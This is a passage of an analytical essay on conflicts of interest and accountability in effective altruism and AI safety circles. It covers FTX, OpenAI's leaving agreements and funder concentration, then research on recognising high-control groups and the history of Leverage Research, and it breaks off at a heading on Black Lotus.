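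MacAskill and Beckstead had close ties to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. In less than nine months of 2022, the FTX Future Fund, which Beckstead ran, gave more than $160 million to EA causes, including about $33 million to organisations connected to MacAskill. When Elon Musk was buying Twitter, MacAskill offered to introduce him to Bankman-Fried. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" FTX collapsed that November with more than $8 billion of its customers' money gone, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

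### What the investigations asked

Effective Ventures (EV), the umbrella charity that then housed CEA, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. According to *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* (2023), Mintz held dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. It found no evidence that anyone at EV, including the trustees, knew about the fraud at FTX. Jason Halperin, who led the investigation, said this was consistent with the testimony at Bankman-Fried's trial, which identified only three other people who knew.

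That is good evidence about the fraud. But EV published none of Mintz's findings on whether its leaders responded sensibly to warnings about a donor's honesty, which is the question that matters to anyone running a charity. EV said that releasing more could expose people who had spoken in confidence and waive its legal privileges.

The inquiry by the Charity Commission, the British regulator, leaves the same question open. According to Protos' *Probe finds Effective Ventures charity acted 'diligently' after FTX collapse*, one trustee of Effective Ventures (Beckstead) was chief executive of the FTX Foundation and another (MacAskill) was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. Civil Society's *Regulator ends investigation into charity backed by failed crypto platform* (2024) reports that the Commission had been concerned about these apparent conflicts of interest but found no evidence of improper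 conduct by the trustees. The Commission was satisfied that they had acted quickly to protect the charity's assets and resolve any conflicts. Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed this as a finding of no wrongdoing. The Commission's praise is mainly for what the trustees did after FTX failed, when it was too late to act on the warnings.

EV paid $26.8 million to settle with FTX's bankruptcy estate. It introduced new procedures, including checks on donors, and decided to turn CEA and its other projects into independent organisations. In *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024), EV's leadership acknowledged mistakes that had hurt the community, but said these were hard to separate from "reasonable decisions that had serious costs". That is fair, but outsiders can't separate them either without seeing what the leaders knew when they made each decision.

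American prosecutors charged Ben Delo, another of CEA's cryptocurrency donors, about two years after the Alameda split. Semafor reports that CEA then announced it was preparing a policy for checking all its donors and had hired an outside firm to research anyone giving more than $20,000 a year. CEA still received $13.9 million from the Future Fund in 2022. A background check can find a criminal record or a lawsuit, but people who had worked for Bankman-Fried had the most useful evidence about him, and CEA's trustees had already heard some of it.

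### What people could have known

None of the people who left Alameda and spoke to TIME had foreseen fraud on this scale, which prosecutors say began in 2019, after the staff had walked out. Ben West, who worked at Alameda for about three months and left in the same exodus, defends the leaders on some points in *Some Comments on the Recent FTX TIME Article* (2023). He thought Bankman-Fried was a bad chief executive, but remembers being paid fairly for equity that nobody had put in writing. He is also at least 80% confident that the story about the broken ownership deal is more complicated than the article implies. He thinks people could have predicted that a firm with bad accounts would continue to have them, but he was astonished by how bad they turned out to be.

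Professionals with much better access also missed the fraud, or at least didn't stop it. Bloomberg Law's *Fenwick & West to Pay $54 Million in FTX Collapse Settlement* (2026) reports that the law firm and the auditor Prager Metis, which is paying almost $11.8 million, have agreed to settle with people who lost money. The settlements don't establish what either firm knew. In the leaders' defense, Semafor adds that a charity's trustees may lack the expertise to weigh such warnings, and that investigating them is a job for regulators, the police and journalists.

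Trustees who can't tell whether a donor is a criminal can still decide not to vouch for him. Suppose that 2% of comparable founders are committing fraud, and that accusations like those from Alameda are made against 60% of the fraudulent founders and 6% of the honest ones. A trustee who hears such accusations should put the chance of fraud at about 17%. Fraud is still unlikely, so it would be wrong to denounce the founder in public, but it would be reckless to assure a stranger that he is trustworthy or to let fellow trustees take jobs at his foundation.

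The people who left also made claims that somebody could have checked. Company records would have shown who owned Alameda, and an accountant could have tried to match its trades with its bank balances. If Alameda had refused to cooperate, the leaders would have had a good reason to stop promoting its owner. West prefers checks that run by default to ones that begin only when somebody is nearly certain of a problem. He is right, because people who depend on a donor will rarely become that certain.

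### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond to an organisation that is getting worse. They can leave (*exit*) or complain in the hope of changing it (*voice*). Leaving is simpler, but managers may not learn why people left. They can learn this from complaints, though complaining takes more effort and may provoke retaliation. The threat of exit can make managers listen, but if the people who care most about quality leave first, the organisation loses its best critics. One of Hirschman's examples was the Nigerian railway, which could go on giving poor service because dissatisfied customers switched to lorries and the state covered its losses.

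Similarly, Alameda's executives threatened to quit to give their complaints more force, and Bankman-Fried let them leave and rebuilt the firm with a few close allies. Losing half the staff would have hurt him more if donors and future employees had treated the departures as a warning.

In a small field, people may keep quiet even when no contract requires it. West says his severance agreement had no clause against criticism, and that Bankman-Fried didn't mind him advising applicants not to join. But another early employee told TIME that Bankman-Fried's influence in EA discouraged people from speaking out, particularly if they wanted to work at EA organisations later.

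A non-disparagement agreement adds a legal threat. Anyone bound by it may not criticise the organisation at all, even by repeating facts that everyone knows, so the organisation can get rid of a critic without having to hear the criticism afterwards. A nondisclosure agreement is narrower and protects only particular information, such as the details of Conjecture's secret projects.

### OpenAI's leaving agreements

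In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose equity that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused anyway, and said that the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

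OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision allowing it to. Vox then published corporate documents, signed by Altman, that gave the company this power. Within days OpenAI promised not to cancel vested equity and released former employees from their non-disparagement terms, except where those terms were mutual. Even if OpenAI never took anyone's equity, the threat of losing it could silence people.

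In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to give up non-disparagement agreements and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts. The following month Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses. He said Anthropic would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns.

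The California law that has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks since January 2026 also protects some whistleblowers. Companies developing the most advanced models may not use a contract to stop a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and they may not punish an employee who reports one. The employee can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. The largest companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

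However, the law covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It doesn't protect contractors, or employees who go to a journalist. EU whistleblower rules are broader. Since August 2026, they have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors and former staff. They can also protect someone who goes public after the authorities have failed to act.

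Neither law would have helped the people who left Alameda much, since their complaint was about a donor's honesty. AI safety nonprofits and funders could fill part of this gap themselves by publicly promising never to ask departing staff to keep quiet about misconduct. They could also tell former staff whom to contact on the board.

### Depending on the AI industry

The worry about today's AI safety funders is that many organisations trying to restrain AI companies depend on money from those companies' investors, employees and friends. The funders face no accusation like the one against Bankman-Fried.

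Among the four largest funders with 2026 estimates, Coefficient Giving accounts for about $1 billion of roughly $1.5 billion, or 66%. One way to measure concentration is to square each funder's share, add the squares and divide one by the total. The result is about two, so grant seekers are roughly as dependent as if two equal-sized funders supplied all the money. The estimates are rough and leave out smaller donors. But not every funder supports every kind of work, so some researchers have only one realistic choice.

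The next largest funder, the OpenAI Foundation, gets its wealth from its stake in OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, also took part. In 2022, Bankman-Fried's companies put about $500 million into Anthropic.

Some people in the field are also linked by marriage. eNCA notes that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Karnofsky, who now also works there. METR, which tests AI companies' models, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. According to Transformer, the centre's founder, Paul Christiano, used to work at OpenAI and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.

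People move between funders and companies, too. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes how he came to lead a team at Open Philanthropy, a funder, where he and his colleagues studied how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it could be. He then joined Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude. He wrote that he was speaking only for himself, but he showed the post to communications staff at both organisations before publishing it.

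Anthropic's stock market listing could deepen this dependence. The company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KQED reports, those shares would be worth $75 billion, about 27 times all the AI safety funding that the Trace database records since 2003. Much of that money may go to causes other than AI safety. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, adds that the company encourages new employees to commit part of their equity to charity, and that some employees have reportedly suggested they will give to EA-oriented organisations. A nonprofit hoping for such a gift has a reason to soften its criticism of Anthropic before any money arrives.

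Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that EA has become too close to AI companies and too willing to let AI inherit the future. He wants humanists to take the lead instead. Even if every funder sold its AI shares, recusal became standard and donors were more varied, his worry about handing over the future would remain, because someone who thinks AI could be a worthy successor to humanity has less reason to stop a company from building it.

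The Center for AI Safety published Williams's article in *AI Frontiers* on the day Anthropic listed its shares. The centre had led a public statement against Anthropic the day before. More than 1,000 people have signed the statement, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. The centre is therefore a party to the dispute, though that doesn't make Williams wrong.

The best reply is that close ties give safety researchers influence they would otherwise lack. Somebody will decide how Anthropic trains and tests Claude, and a person who worries about catastrophe will probably decide better than one who doesn't. Outsiders usually can't study an unreleased model without the company's permission. The ties also haven't produced agreement. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a debate over whether to persuade AI developers to stop or to help the most responsible ones stay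 ahead. The Center for AI Safety received grants from Coefficient in 2022 and 2023, but it campaigns against Anthropic.

This answers the claim that everyone with such ties is captured, but it is less reassuring about any particular person's judgement. Hirschman noticed that American officials who opposed the Vietnam War seldom resigned, because the worse the policy became, the more they could believe they were needed inside to moderate it. AI company employees with valuable shares also have a financial reason to believe they are needed inside. Employees who join a company to make it safer could write down beforehand what would make them leave, and give the list to a friend who doesn't work there.

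### What each remedy would have changed

| Remedy | FTX | OpenAI's leaving agreements | Ties to AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent board | Trustees without FTX roles could have decided whether to take the money or endorse the donor | Directors who read the standard agreement could have stopped its use | Directors can overrule a conflicted manager, but will hesitate to offend the main funder |
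| Recusal | MacAskill and Beckstead would have left every decision about FTX to others | Little, because most managers owned equity and shared the company's interest in silence | Grantmakers would not judge work about a company in which they or their partners own shares |
| Published conflicts | Little, because both men's roles at the Future Fund were already public | Applicants who saw the agreement could have objected before joining | Readers could allow for the conflict, but it would remain |
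| Several funders | EV could have refused FTX's money without closing projects | Little | This helps only if the other funders' wealth doesn't also come from AI |
| Outside investigator | An accountant could have checked the leavers' claims in 2018 | An investigator could have interviewed leavers, if OpenAI had released them from their promises | An investigator could test whether a funder avoids grants that would hurt its investments |

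Disclosing conflicts of interest is the easiest remedy, but also the weakest. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. The announcement disclosed that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and lived in the same house as her brother Dario and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI at the time. The disclosure was very candid, but the grant went ahead. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a scholarly chapter on these donors, identifies the underlying tension in trying to make AI safer by helping leading companies advance it.

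Independent boards are stronger, but they can also fail. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him then left the board. The directors had explained their decision badly, and giving better reasons might have won over more of the staff. Even so, a board can't easily remove a leader when nearly all the staff are ready to leave with him.

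An outside investigator would have made the most difference at Alameda if EA's leaders had hired one in 2018. EV commissioned Mintz only after FTX had failed, and hired lawyers to investigate Owen Cotton-Barratt only after a magazine article. A charity can avoid this delay by deciding in advance what will set off an inquiry. It could require one whenever a donor would supply more than a fifth of its income, or whenever two former colleagues independently question a leader's honesty. The investigator should talk to people who have left, report to trustees with no ties to the person concerned, and have the right to publish a short summary that the charity can't edit.

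The charity must then be able to afford to act on what its trustees learn. Finding more funders takes years, and in AI safety many new funders will have made their money from AI. Meanwhile, the charity can build a reserve that covers a year's costs and decide which projects it would close if its largest donor left.

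## Recognising a high-control group: the research

Someone who gets their job, home and friends from one group is badly placed to object to its leaders, just as a charity that would collapse without its main donor is badly placed to object to that donor. In a high-control group, the leaders take advantage of this dependence. Psychiatrists, sociologists and former members have tried for more than sixty years to work out how to recognise such groups. They have produced several checklists but still disagree about the theory behind them.

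Much of the argument concerns one organisation, the Unification Church, founded by the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon. Its members became known as Moonies. A former Moonie wrote one of the most popular checklists, and the best-known evidence against the idea of brainwashing comes from a sociologist who lived in the church's centres.

### Lifton's eight criteria

In Hong Kong in the mid-1950s, the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese people who had been through "thought reform" in Communist China. Most of the Westerners had been in prison there. His 1961 book, *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, lists eight features of a setting that tries to remake what people believe.

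| Criterion | What it means |
|---|---|
| Milieu control | The group controls what members read, hear and say to one another |
| Mystical manipulation | Leaders stage events that seem to prove the group has a higher purpose |
| Demand for purity | The world divides into pure and impure, and members always fall short |
| Cult of confession | Members must confess their faults, which gives the group power over them |
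| Sacred science | The doctrine is beyond question and also claims to be scientific |
| Loading the language | Stock phrases bring difficult discussions to an end |
| Doctrine over person | When experience contradicts the doctrine, members must doubt their experience |
| Dispensing of existence | The group decides whose lives count, and outsiders' and leavers' don't |

An innocent group can match part of this list. AI safety researchers use plenty of jargon, and many think their work matters more than almost anything else. It is more worrying if someone says they are exhausted and others reply that committed people don't get tired.

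Lifton drew the criteria from his interviews and never turned them into a scored test. The prisoners he interviewed could not leave, so applying the list to groups that people join voluntarily is an analogy. Even in prison the methods had limited success, and few of the Westerners seemed converted when they were released.

### Hassan's BITE model

The Unification Church recruited Steven Hassan in 1974, when he was a 19-year-old student. By his account, he converted within two weeks and then worked 18 to 21 hours a day without pay. He left in 1976, after he fell asleep at the wheel of a fundraising van and former members talked to him while he was recovering. Learning about Lifton's criteria helped him decide to leave.

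Hassan later developed the BITE model, which sorts methods of control into four kinds: behaviour, information, thought and emotion. A group might restrict sleep (behaviour), lie to recruits (information), treat questions as rebellion (thought), and teach that anyone who leaves will suffer a terrible fate (emotion).

Hassan tested the model decades later in his doctoral dissertation, *The BITE Model of Authoritarian Control* (2020). He asked 1,044 people how often they had experienced each of 132 things. About 83% were former members of high-control groups, and 71% had grown up in their group. Most came from two religions, the Jehovah's Witnesses and the Mormons. Hassan found them through his own websites, social media and forums for former members, and he accepts that this limits how far the results apply to other groups.

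People who reported one kind of control tended to report the others. The analysis produced one main dimension, which explained 35% of the variation in answers, so the survey doesn't support treating the four kinds of control as separate. The answers were highly consistent with one another, but that is easy to achieve with 132 similar questions. A useful test would check whether the questionnaire separates harmful groups from demanding but harmless ones. Hassan included some groups he considered harmless, such as the Boy Scouts, but didn't report whether their members scored lower.

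### The ICSA checklist and bounded choice

The International Cultic Studies Association (ICSA), a network of researchers, clinicians and former members, publishes a checklist by the sociologist Janja Lalich and the psychologist Michael Langone. Its items include unquestioning commitment to a leader who answers to nobody, punishment for doubt, an us-versus-them mentality, and pressure to cut ties with family. People have applied lists like this to many groups, including Leverage Research. ICSA describes the checklist as an aid to analysis and warns against using it as a scale for deciding whether a group is a cult.

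Researchers close to ICSA have also produced a formal scale, the Group Psychological Abuse Scale. According to Psychiatric Times, it came from a study of 308 former members of 101 groups. Its four dimensions are compliance, exploitation, mind control and anxious dependency. The study covered a much wider range of groups than Hassan's, but the two differ in how many dimensions they measure, and both rely heavily on former members.

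Lalich's own theory, "bounded choice", is meant to explain why intelligent people stay. Her 2004 book compares Heaven's Gate, 39 of whose members killed themselves in 1997, with the Democratic Workers Party, a Marxist group in California she had belonged to for about ten years. She found in both groups a charismatic leader, a belief system that promised total transformation, formal rules, and strong pressure from other members. Together, these left members free to choose only among options that made sense inside the group. A party member who believed that the revolution depended on the party could decide to work all night but would hardly have seen quitting as an option.

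Two extreme cases can't show how often the same four features occur in groups that do no harm. The party is still the closest parallel here to an AI safety group, because it was secular and its members thought their work was urgent.

### How many people became Moonies

In the 1970s anxious parents heard that the Moonies' methods were irresistible and irreversible. Some paid "deprogrammers" tens of thousands of dollars or pounds to kidnap their adult children and lock them up until they gave up their beliefs.

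Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, decided to check. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (Barker, 2011), she describes spending about two years negotiating with the church. She insisted on independent funding and a complete list of British members, so she could pick interviewees at random. Her interviews usually lasted eight hours or more. She also lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time and gave questionnaires to members and to comparison groups.

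Barker then followed more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. The church had almost complete control of the setting. Guests rarely got to talk without a member present, and a member might even go with them to the bathroom. Yet 90% did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. The Spectator (1984) reports that 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later.

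An American study, *Psychological induction into the large-group* (Galanter, 1980), produced similar results. In it, 71% of potential recruits dropped out after the first two-day workshop and 9% eventually joined. The joiners had weaker personal ties outside the church than the people who dropped out later.

These numbers refute the claim that the workshops were irresistible. They don't show that the church was harmless, since someone who works 18 hours a day without pay and leaves after two years has still lost those years. Defenders of the mind-control theory also replied that turning 4% of weekend guests into full-time missionaries is remarkable. They pointed out that only about 1% of people at Billy Graham's Christian rallies came forward at the end, and that those people then went home to their jobs.

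### Why sociologists avoid "brainwashing" and "cult"

Most scholars of new religions reject brainwashing as an explanation. According to Barker's *In God's Name*, they regard the word as little more than a metaphor, which conveys the speaker's distaste for a conversion without explaining how it happened. Often the only evidence that someone has lost their free will is that they now believe something strange. Critics also point out that established religions do many of the same things as the groups accused of brainwashing. Convents, for example, have vows of obedience, little sleep and limited contact with the outside world.

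Many sociologists avoid "cult" for similar reasons and say "new religious movement" instead. The words had practical consequences, because kidnapping a convert can look like a rescue if people believe the convert has no will of their own. In 1987 a court convicted a committee member of FAIR, a British anti-cult group, of kidnapping and injuring a Scientologist. Barker found that people who had been kidnapped in this way often went back to their movement more fanatical than before and no longer trusted their parents, although most would probably have left the movement anyway.

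The other side tried to win official backing. Langone, Miller and colleagues argued in *Report of the APA Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques* that deceptive persuasion had seriously harmed thousands of people and families. In 1987 a board of the American Psychological Association (APA) rejected the report for lack of scientific rigour, but said it didn't have enough information to take a position of its own.

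The two sides agree on more than their vocabulary suggests. Barker spent ten years getting to know "Amy", who went to prison for her part in an attempted hijacking on behalf of a spiritual movement. Amy had joined through a yoga class because she wanted to improve the world. The movement cut her off from her family and sent members who became close friends to different parts of the world. If she expressed doubts, she was told to stop intellectualising. At a remote training centre, she fasted, slept little and suffered sexual abuse from her trainer. Barker refuses to call Amy brainwashed, but she thinks isolating members from one another made them easier to control, because they couldn't find out that others had doubts too.

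The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki suggested that brainwashing is mainly a way of keeping members. On this view, Barker's workshop figures don't settle the question of brainwashing, because they mostly measure recruitment. How hard it is for a committed member to leave matters more.

### Why strict churches do well

The economist Laurence Iannaccone asked why churches that demand a great deal often do better than relaxed ones. His answer begins with free riders, people who enjoy what a group provides but contribute little. *Religious Clubs* (Carvalho, 2018) gives the example of San Francisco's Summer of Love in 1967, when young idealists offered free food, clothing and medical care to anyone who came. The next year many people came only for the free things, and the movement collapsed.

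A strict church can avoid this by making apparently pointless demands, such as wearing odd clothes or giving up ordinary entertainment. In a passage quoted by Everyday Sociology Blog's *Strict vs. Lax Churches* (2008), Iannaccone says that "the seductive middle-ground is eliminated". The demands put off people who are only half committed. They also make life outside the church less rewarding, so those who remain put more of their time into the church.

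Suppose 100 people run a community that provides meals, childcare and company. Fifty are committed and give ten hours a week each, and the other fifty are half-committed and give two. The average is six hours, and each member gets benefits worth 10 points for every hour of that average. Committed members enjoy the work, but the half-committed find it a chore and lose 20 points by doing their two hours. Social life outside the group is worth 90 points a week to each half-committed member and 20 to each committed one. The group then tells everyone to give up their outside social life.

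| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Half-committed member who stays | 60 − 20 + 90 = 130 points | At most 100 − 20 = 80 points, so they leave and keep their 90 |
| Committed member | 60 + 20 = 80 points | 100 points |
| Mistreatment a committed member will bear before leaving | Up to 60 points | Up to 80 points, or 100 once their outside friends have gone |

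The committed members are 20 points better off, even though the rule itself produces nothing. Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues tested the idea in *Endogenous Group Formation via Unproductive Costs* (2010), using a laboratory game in which players could keep money or put it into a shared pot. Some chose to join groups that taxed the money they kept, and they did better as a result, mainly because the tax kept out people who wouldn't contribute.

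As the last row of the table shows, the rule that drives out free riders also removes what a member would go back to, so a leader can treat people much worse before they leave. The rule also selects for people who had little outside the group to begin with, as Galanter found among the Moonies. A founder could introduce the rule with good intentions and still produce both effects, and a worse successor could then exploit it.

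In the example, total work also falls by a sixth, from 600 hours a week to 500. That may not matter to a church that exists for its members, but it does matter to an AI safety group that exists to do research.

Strict demands can also select for something other than commitment. Carvalho suggests that strange beliefs help similar people find each other, because such beliefs are much easier for some people to entertain than for others. A group that tests newcomers with strange beliefs may end up with people who share a background and a sense of humour and mistake this for a shared commitment.

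An AI safety group that wants evidence of commitment should ask for something that is also useful to the candidate outside the group. A paid work trial takes effort, but it gives the candidate experience and perhaps a reference. Moving into the group's house, working every weekend and dropping friends who don't understand the mission also take effort, but they leave the candidate with less to return to if they quit the group.

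### What makes people call a group a cult

Clearer Thinking, a website with free tools for better reasoning, has a quiz for judging how cult-like a group is. Users rate the group from 0 to 4 on 15 traits and later say how much of a cult they think it is, from 0% to 100%. In *What makes something a cult?*, Travis M. reports data from 1,528 people who completed the quiz. The trait analysis includes only people who rated a group they belonged to or had left.

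Of the 15 traits, discouraging members from seeking outside information correlated most strongly with calling the group a cult. Unusual predictions about the future correlated most weakly (0.36, where 1 is a perfect correlation), followed by unusual practices (0.41). When the analysis considered all 15 traits together, pressure to conform mattered most, and large demands on members' time made no clear difference. The traits and whether someone was a current member explained 63% of the variation in people's verdicts.

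This suggests that predicting an AI catastrophe won't by itself make a group seem like a cult to its members, whereas telling them not to read its critics might. But the quiz measures perception, not harm. The same person rated the traits and gave the verdict, so someone angry with a group could mark it down on everything. Users had also chosen to take a quiz about cults, and had just answered 15 questions taken largely from the literature on cults, which may have influenced their verdicts.

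### The Victorian inquiry

The most extensive recent official investigation is the Parliament of Victoria's *Inquiry into the recruitment methods and impacts of cults* (2026), in Australia. The inquiry committee received 291 submissions and 317 answers to an anonymous questionnaire, and made 98 findings in July 2026. It decided against defining "cult" in law and recommended judging groups by their behaviour, regardless of their beliefs. It also wants the state to create a criminal offence of group-based coercion by February 2029, after the state's law reform commission has worked out the details.

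The Parliament of Victoria's *In their words* (2026) lists three signs of a genuine group. People join voluntarily and know what they are joining, they can express doubt without punishment or rejection, and they can leave without losing family, friends, financial security or safety. The report says courts should look at the whole pattern of behaviour, since a dress code or a request for money may mean little by itself.

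The committee's evidence can't establish its claim that these signs "reliably distinguish" the two kinds of group. Parliament of Victoria reports that 77.9% of questionnaire respondents had experienced isolation from family and friends. Isolation is a very good sign of trouble if only 5% of people in demanding but healthy groups would say the same, but a poor one if 60% would. The committee heard mainly about harmful groups, so it couldn't tell which figure is closer to the truth. It acknowledges that research in this area is limited.

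Alex Burns, a political scientist who belongs to the Temple of Set, a small occult religion, told the inquiry that its approach relied heavily on ICSA's tradition. Burns (2025), in *Inquiry Into the Recruitment Methods and Impacts of Cults*, pointed out that political parties also offer belonging and purpose, and that security vetting also controls information. A Christian witness worried that a law couldn't separate practices from beliefs, since some frightening teachings come from the Bible. "How do you define it and not cross the line?" she asked, according to AAP's *Christians push back on very dangerous cult laws*. The committee's chair replied that nobody was proposing a law against churches. Burns's objection weakens the broad items on checklists, such as offering a purpose, much more than the committee's three signs, because a political party doesn't normally cut someone off from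 their family when they resign.

### Demanding or controlling?

The Thing of Things blog post *Information control, isolation, and ideological abuse*, by a writer who has freelanced for CEA, applies a book about abuse in Catholic religious orders to effective altruism and the rationalist community. The book is by Dysmas de Lassus, who heads the Carthusians, monks who live mostly in silence and rarely see their families. Some very isolated orders are healthier than others with looser rules, so the amount of isolation is a poor guide to an order's health. Whether the order's work requires the isolation is a better guide. Silence makes sense for hermits, but it is suspicious in an order that is supposed to help the poor.

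A healthy order may limit monks to a few letters a month, but it lets them write what they like, and nobody reads their mail. Similarly, an AI safety organisation can forbid staff to describe a dangerous method, but it shouldn't stop them from telling a partner or therapist that they are miserable. The blogger thinks the most important information is news of people who have left, because members can learn from it what is wrong with the group and how somebody got out.

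| What to find out | Demanding but healthy | Controlling |
|---|---|---|
| What did people know before they joined? | The hours, the pay, the beliefs and who is in charge | A friendly version, with the real demands coming later |
| What can members tell family and friends? | Anything except specific confidential facts | Nothing that makes the group look bad |
| Can members share doubts with each other? | Yes, without going through a leader | Only with a leader, who may punish them |
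| What do members hear about people who left? | Roughly why they left and where they went | Nothing, or that they were weak or wicked |
| What does leaving cost? | Usually a job or a role | Home, friends or family as well |
| Who can overrule the leader? | A board or another outside body | Nobody |

The best-supported warning signs are that members would lose a lot by leaving and can't freely share doubts, because people on both sides of the brainwashing debate consider these important. Agreement among the checklists is weaker evidence. Hassan learned from Lifton, Clearer Thinking took most of its questions from earlier research on cults, and the Victorian committee drew on the same tradition, so the checklists may all contain the same mistakes.

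The evidence is thinnest for small secular groups, such as a dozen researchers sharing a house, because most of the data come from large religions. Such a group may also have no written rules to inspect. Researchers could learn much more by surveying members of many demanding groups, including monasteries, start-ups and AI safety houses, and surveying them again five years later, after some have left. Anyone worried about a group should talk to several people who have left it, including some the group didn't suggest, and to some current members.

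## What went wrong at Leverage Research, Black Lotus and the Zizians

Several small secular groups in and around the rationalist community have gone badly wrong, though researchers have rarely studied groups of this kind. At Leverage Research, staff experimented on their own minds, and some had mental health crises. Former partners accused Brent Dill, who led a festival camp called Black Lotus, of abuse. Authorities have linked the Zizians, a loose circle of vegan anarchists, to six violent deaths.

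Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025) compares all three groups. Brennan spoke to ten people who had been in or close to such groups, and to others who knew the rationalist community in its early years. Brennan is a rationalist, and the interviewees included Brennan's exes, former clients and the father of Brennan's child's best friend. People who would have avoided a journalist talked openly, but Brennan may also judge them kindly because of these ties. The comparison with Catholic religious orders appeared on Brennan's blog, Thing of Things, so the two pieces aren't independent evidence.

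### Leverage Research

The philosopher Geoff Anders founded Leverage Research in 2011 to work out how minds and societies function and use that knowledge to improve the world. The organisation broke up in 2019. *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, an anonymous LessWrong post from 2021, describes its eventual goal as taking over the American or world government. The writer, who had friends at Leverage, also says members believed that no other organisation had a plan that could save the world. Someone at LessWrong vouched for the writer's good standing in the community, but not for the post's contents.

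Leverage ran an apartment building in Oakland where its members worked and perhaps half of them lived. According to Brennan, it also provided their meals and transport and handled their mail. Researchers mostly made friends and dated inside the organisation, and some felt helpless in the outside world after they left. Leverage had no policy on managers dating their staff, and over ten years Anders had relationships with three women who worked there. The anonymous writer had no reason to think any of these relationships was non-consensual, but considered them questionable management.

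Much of the work was psychological. Anders had developed "Connection Theory", which was supposed to explain how a person's goals, beliefs and other mental processes fit together. In "charting", a trainer helped someone draw a diagram of these connections to find and fix whatever was causing a problem. In "belief reporting", people firmly resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. The results could mislead them. For example, someone who was only irritated with their partner that day might report not loving them and end the relationship.

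Everyone on the payroll had to have these "debugging" sessions with a trainer, who was both therapist and manager, so anyone who told their trainer about a panic attack was also telling the person who assessed their work. Some sessions lasted six hours. Brennan describes a trainer who broke people down in marathon sessions and couldn't sleep because her own sessions gave her panic attacks. The anonymous writer knew people outside Leverage who said charting had helped them greatly, but also people inside who had done a lot of it and felt that their minds had fragmented in ways they found hard to reverse.

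The stranger beliefs developed gradually. When Connection Theory turned out to be incomplete, researchers tried "bodywork", which involved physical contact between trainer and trainee. They came to think that mental processes, which they called "demons", could pass from one person to another through tiny facial expressions and other unconscious signals. The term was a metaphor at first, but over time many became convinced that the occult was a real and powerful way to influence the subconscious. Even deciding who would collect the groceries could mean working around somebody's belief in demons. Eventually these beliefs became part of existing quarrels, and factions used occult rituals against each other.

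Secrecy made it harder for anyone to intervene. Members signed agreements that barred them from publishing almost anything, and one person was sternly reprimanded for starting a personal blog on an unrelated topic. Leverage's research groups also kept their work secret from each other, much as MIRI's researchers did, but Leverage's secret work included experiments on the staff. Members of the healthier groups couldn't see what was happening in the others, and members of the troubled groups began to suspect sabotage. Leverage was also reluctant to fire people and instead moved them from group to group, including some whom Connection Theory was harming and some who were harming others.

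Leverage's groups differed so much that former members can give very different accounts and all be telling the truth. The group that started a cryptocurrency called Reserve had a practical goal and stayed fairly normal, but even people at Leverage thought the groups devoted to ten-hour debugging sessions were more like cults.

In October 2021 Zoe Curzi, a former member of Leverage, published a long account of her time there. She described people who feared that colleagues were invading their minds, and severe psychological symptoms that continued after she left. Commenters on *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* discussed reports of seances, crystals used to clear negative energy, and a man who believed that Immanuel Kant was teaching him live across time. One asked why nobody had realised that this man was having a breakdown. Another replied that people often miss such things,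 and recalled an acquaintance who said God was talking to him through his cereal box, which a friend had taken for a metaphor. It must be even harder to notice a breakdown where colleagues already talk about demons and may or may not mean it literally.

Anders responded with a public letter of sympathy, and in 2022 Leverage published the results of its own inquiry, which found that a small minority of former members had very bad experiences and most had better ones. This fits the other accounts, but an overall rate can hide harm concentrated in one group. If 40 people work in five groups of eight, and six people in one group suffer lasting harm, the overall rate is 15% but the rate in that group is 75%.

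The people with the worst experiences have the least reason to trust an inquiry run by the organisation that hurt them. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on clear thinking, had this difficulty when it invited current and former staff to talk frankly about its past. One participant found the event healing, but a former head of workshops had declined to come because he couldn't believe he would be welcome or safe.

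### Black Lotus

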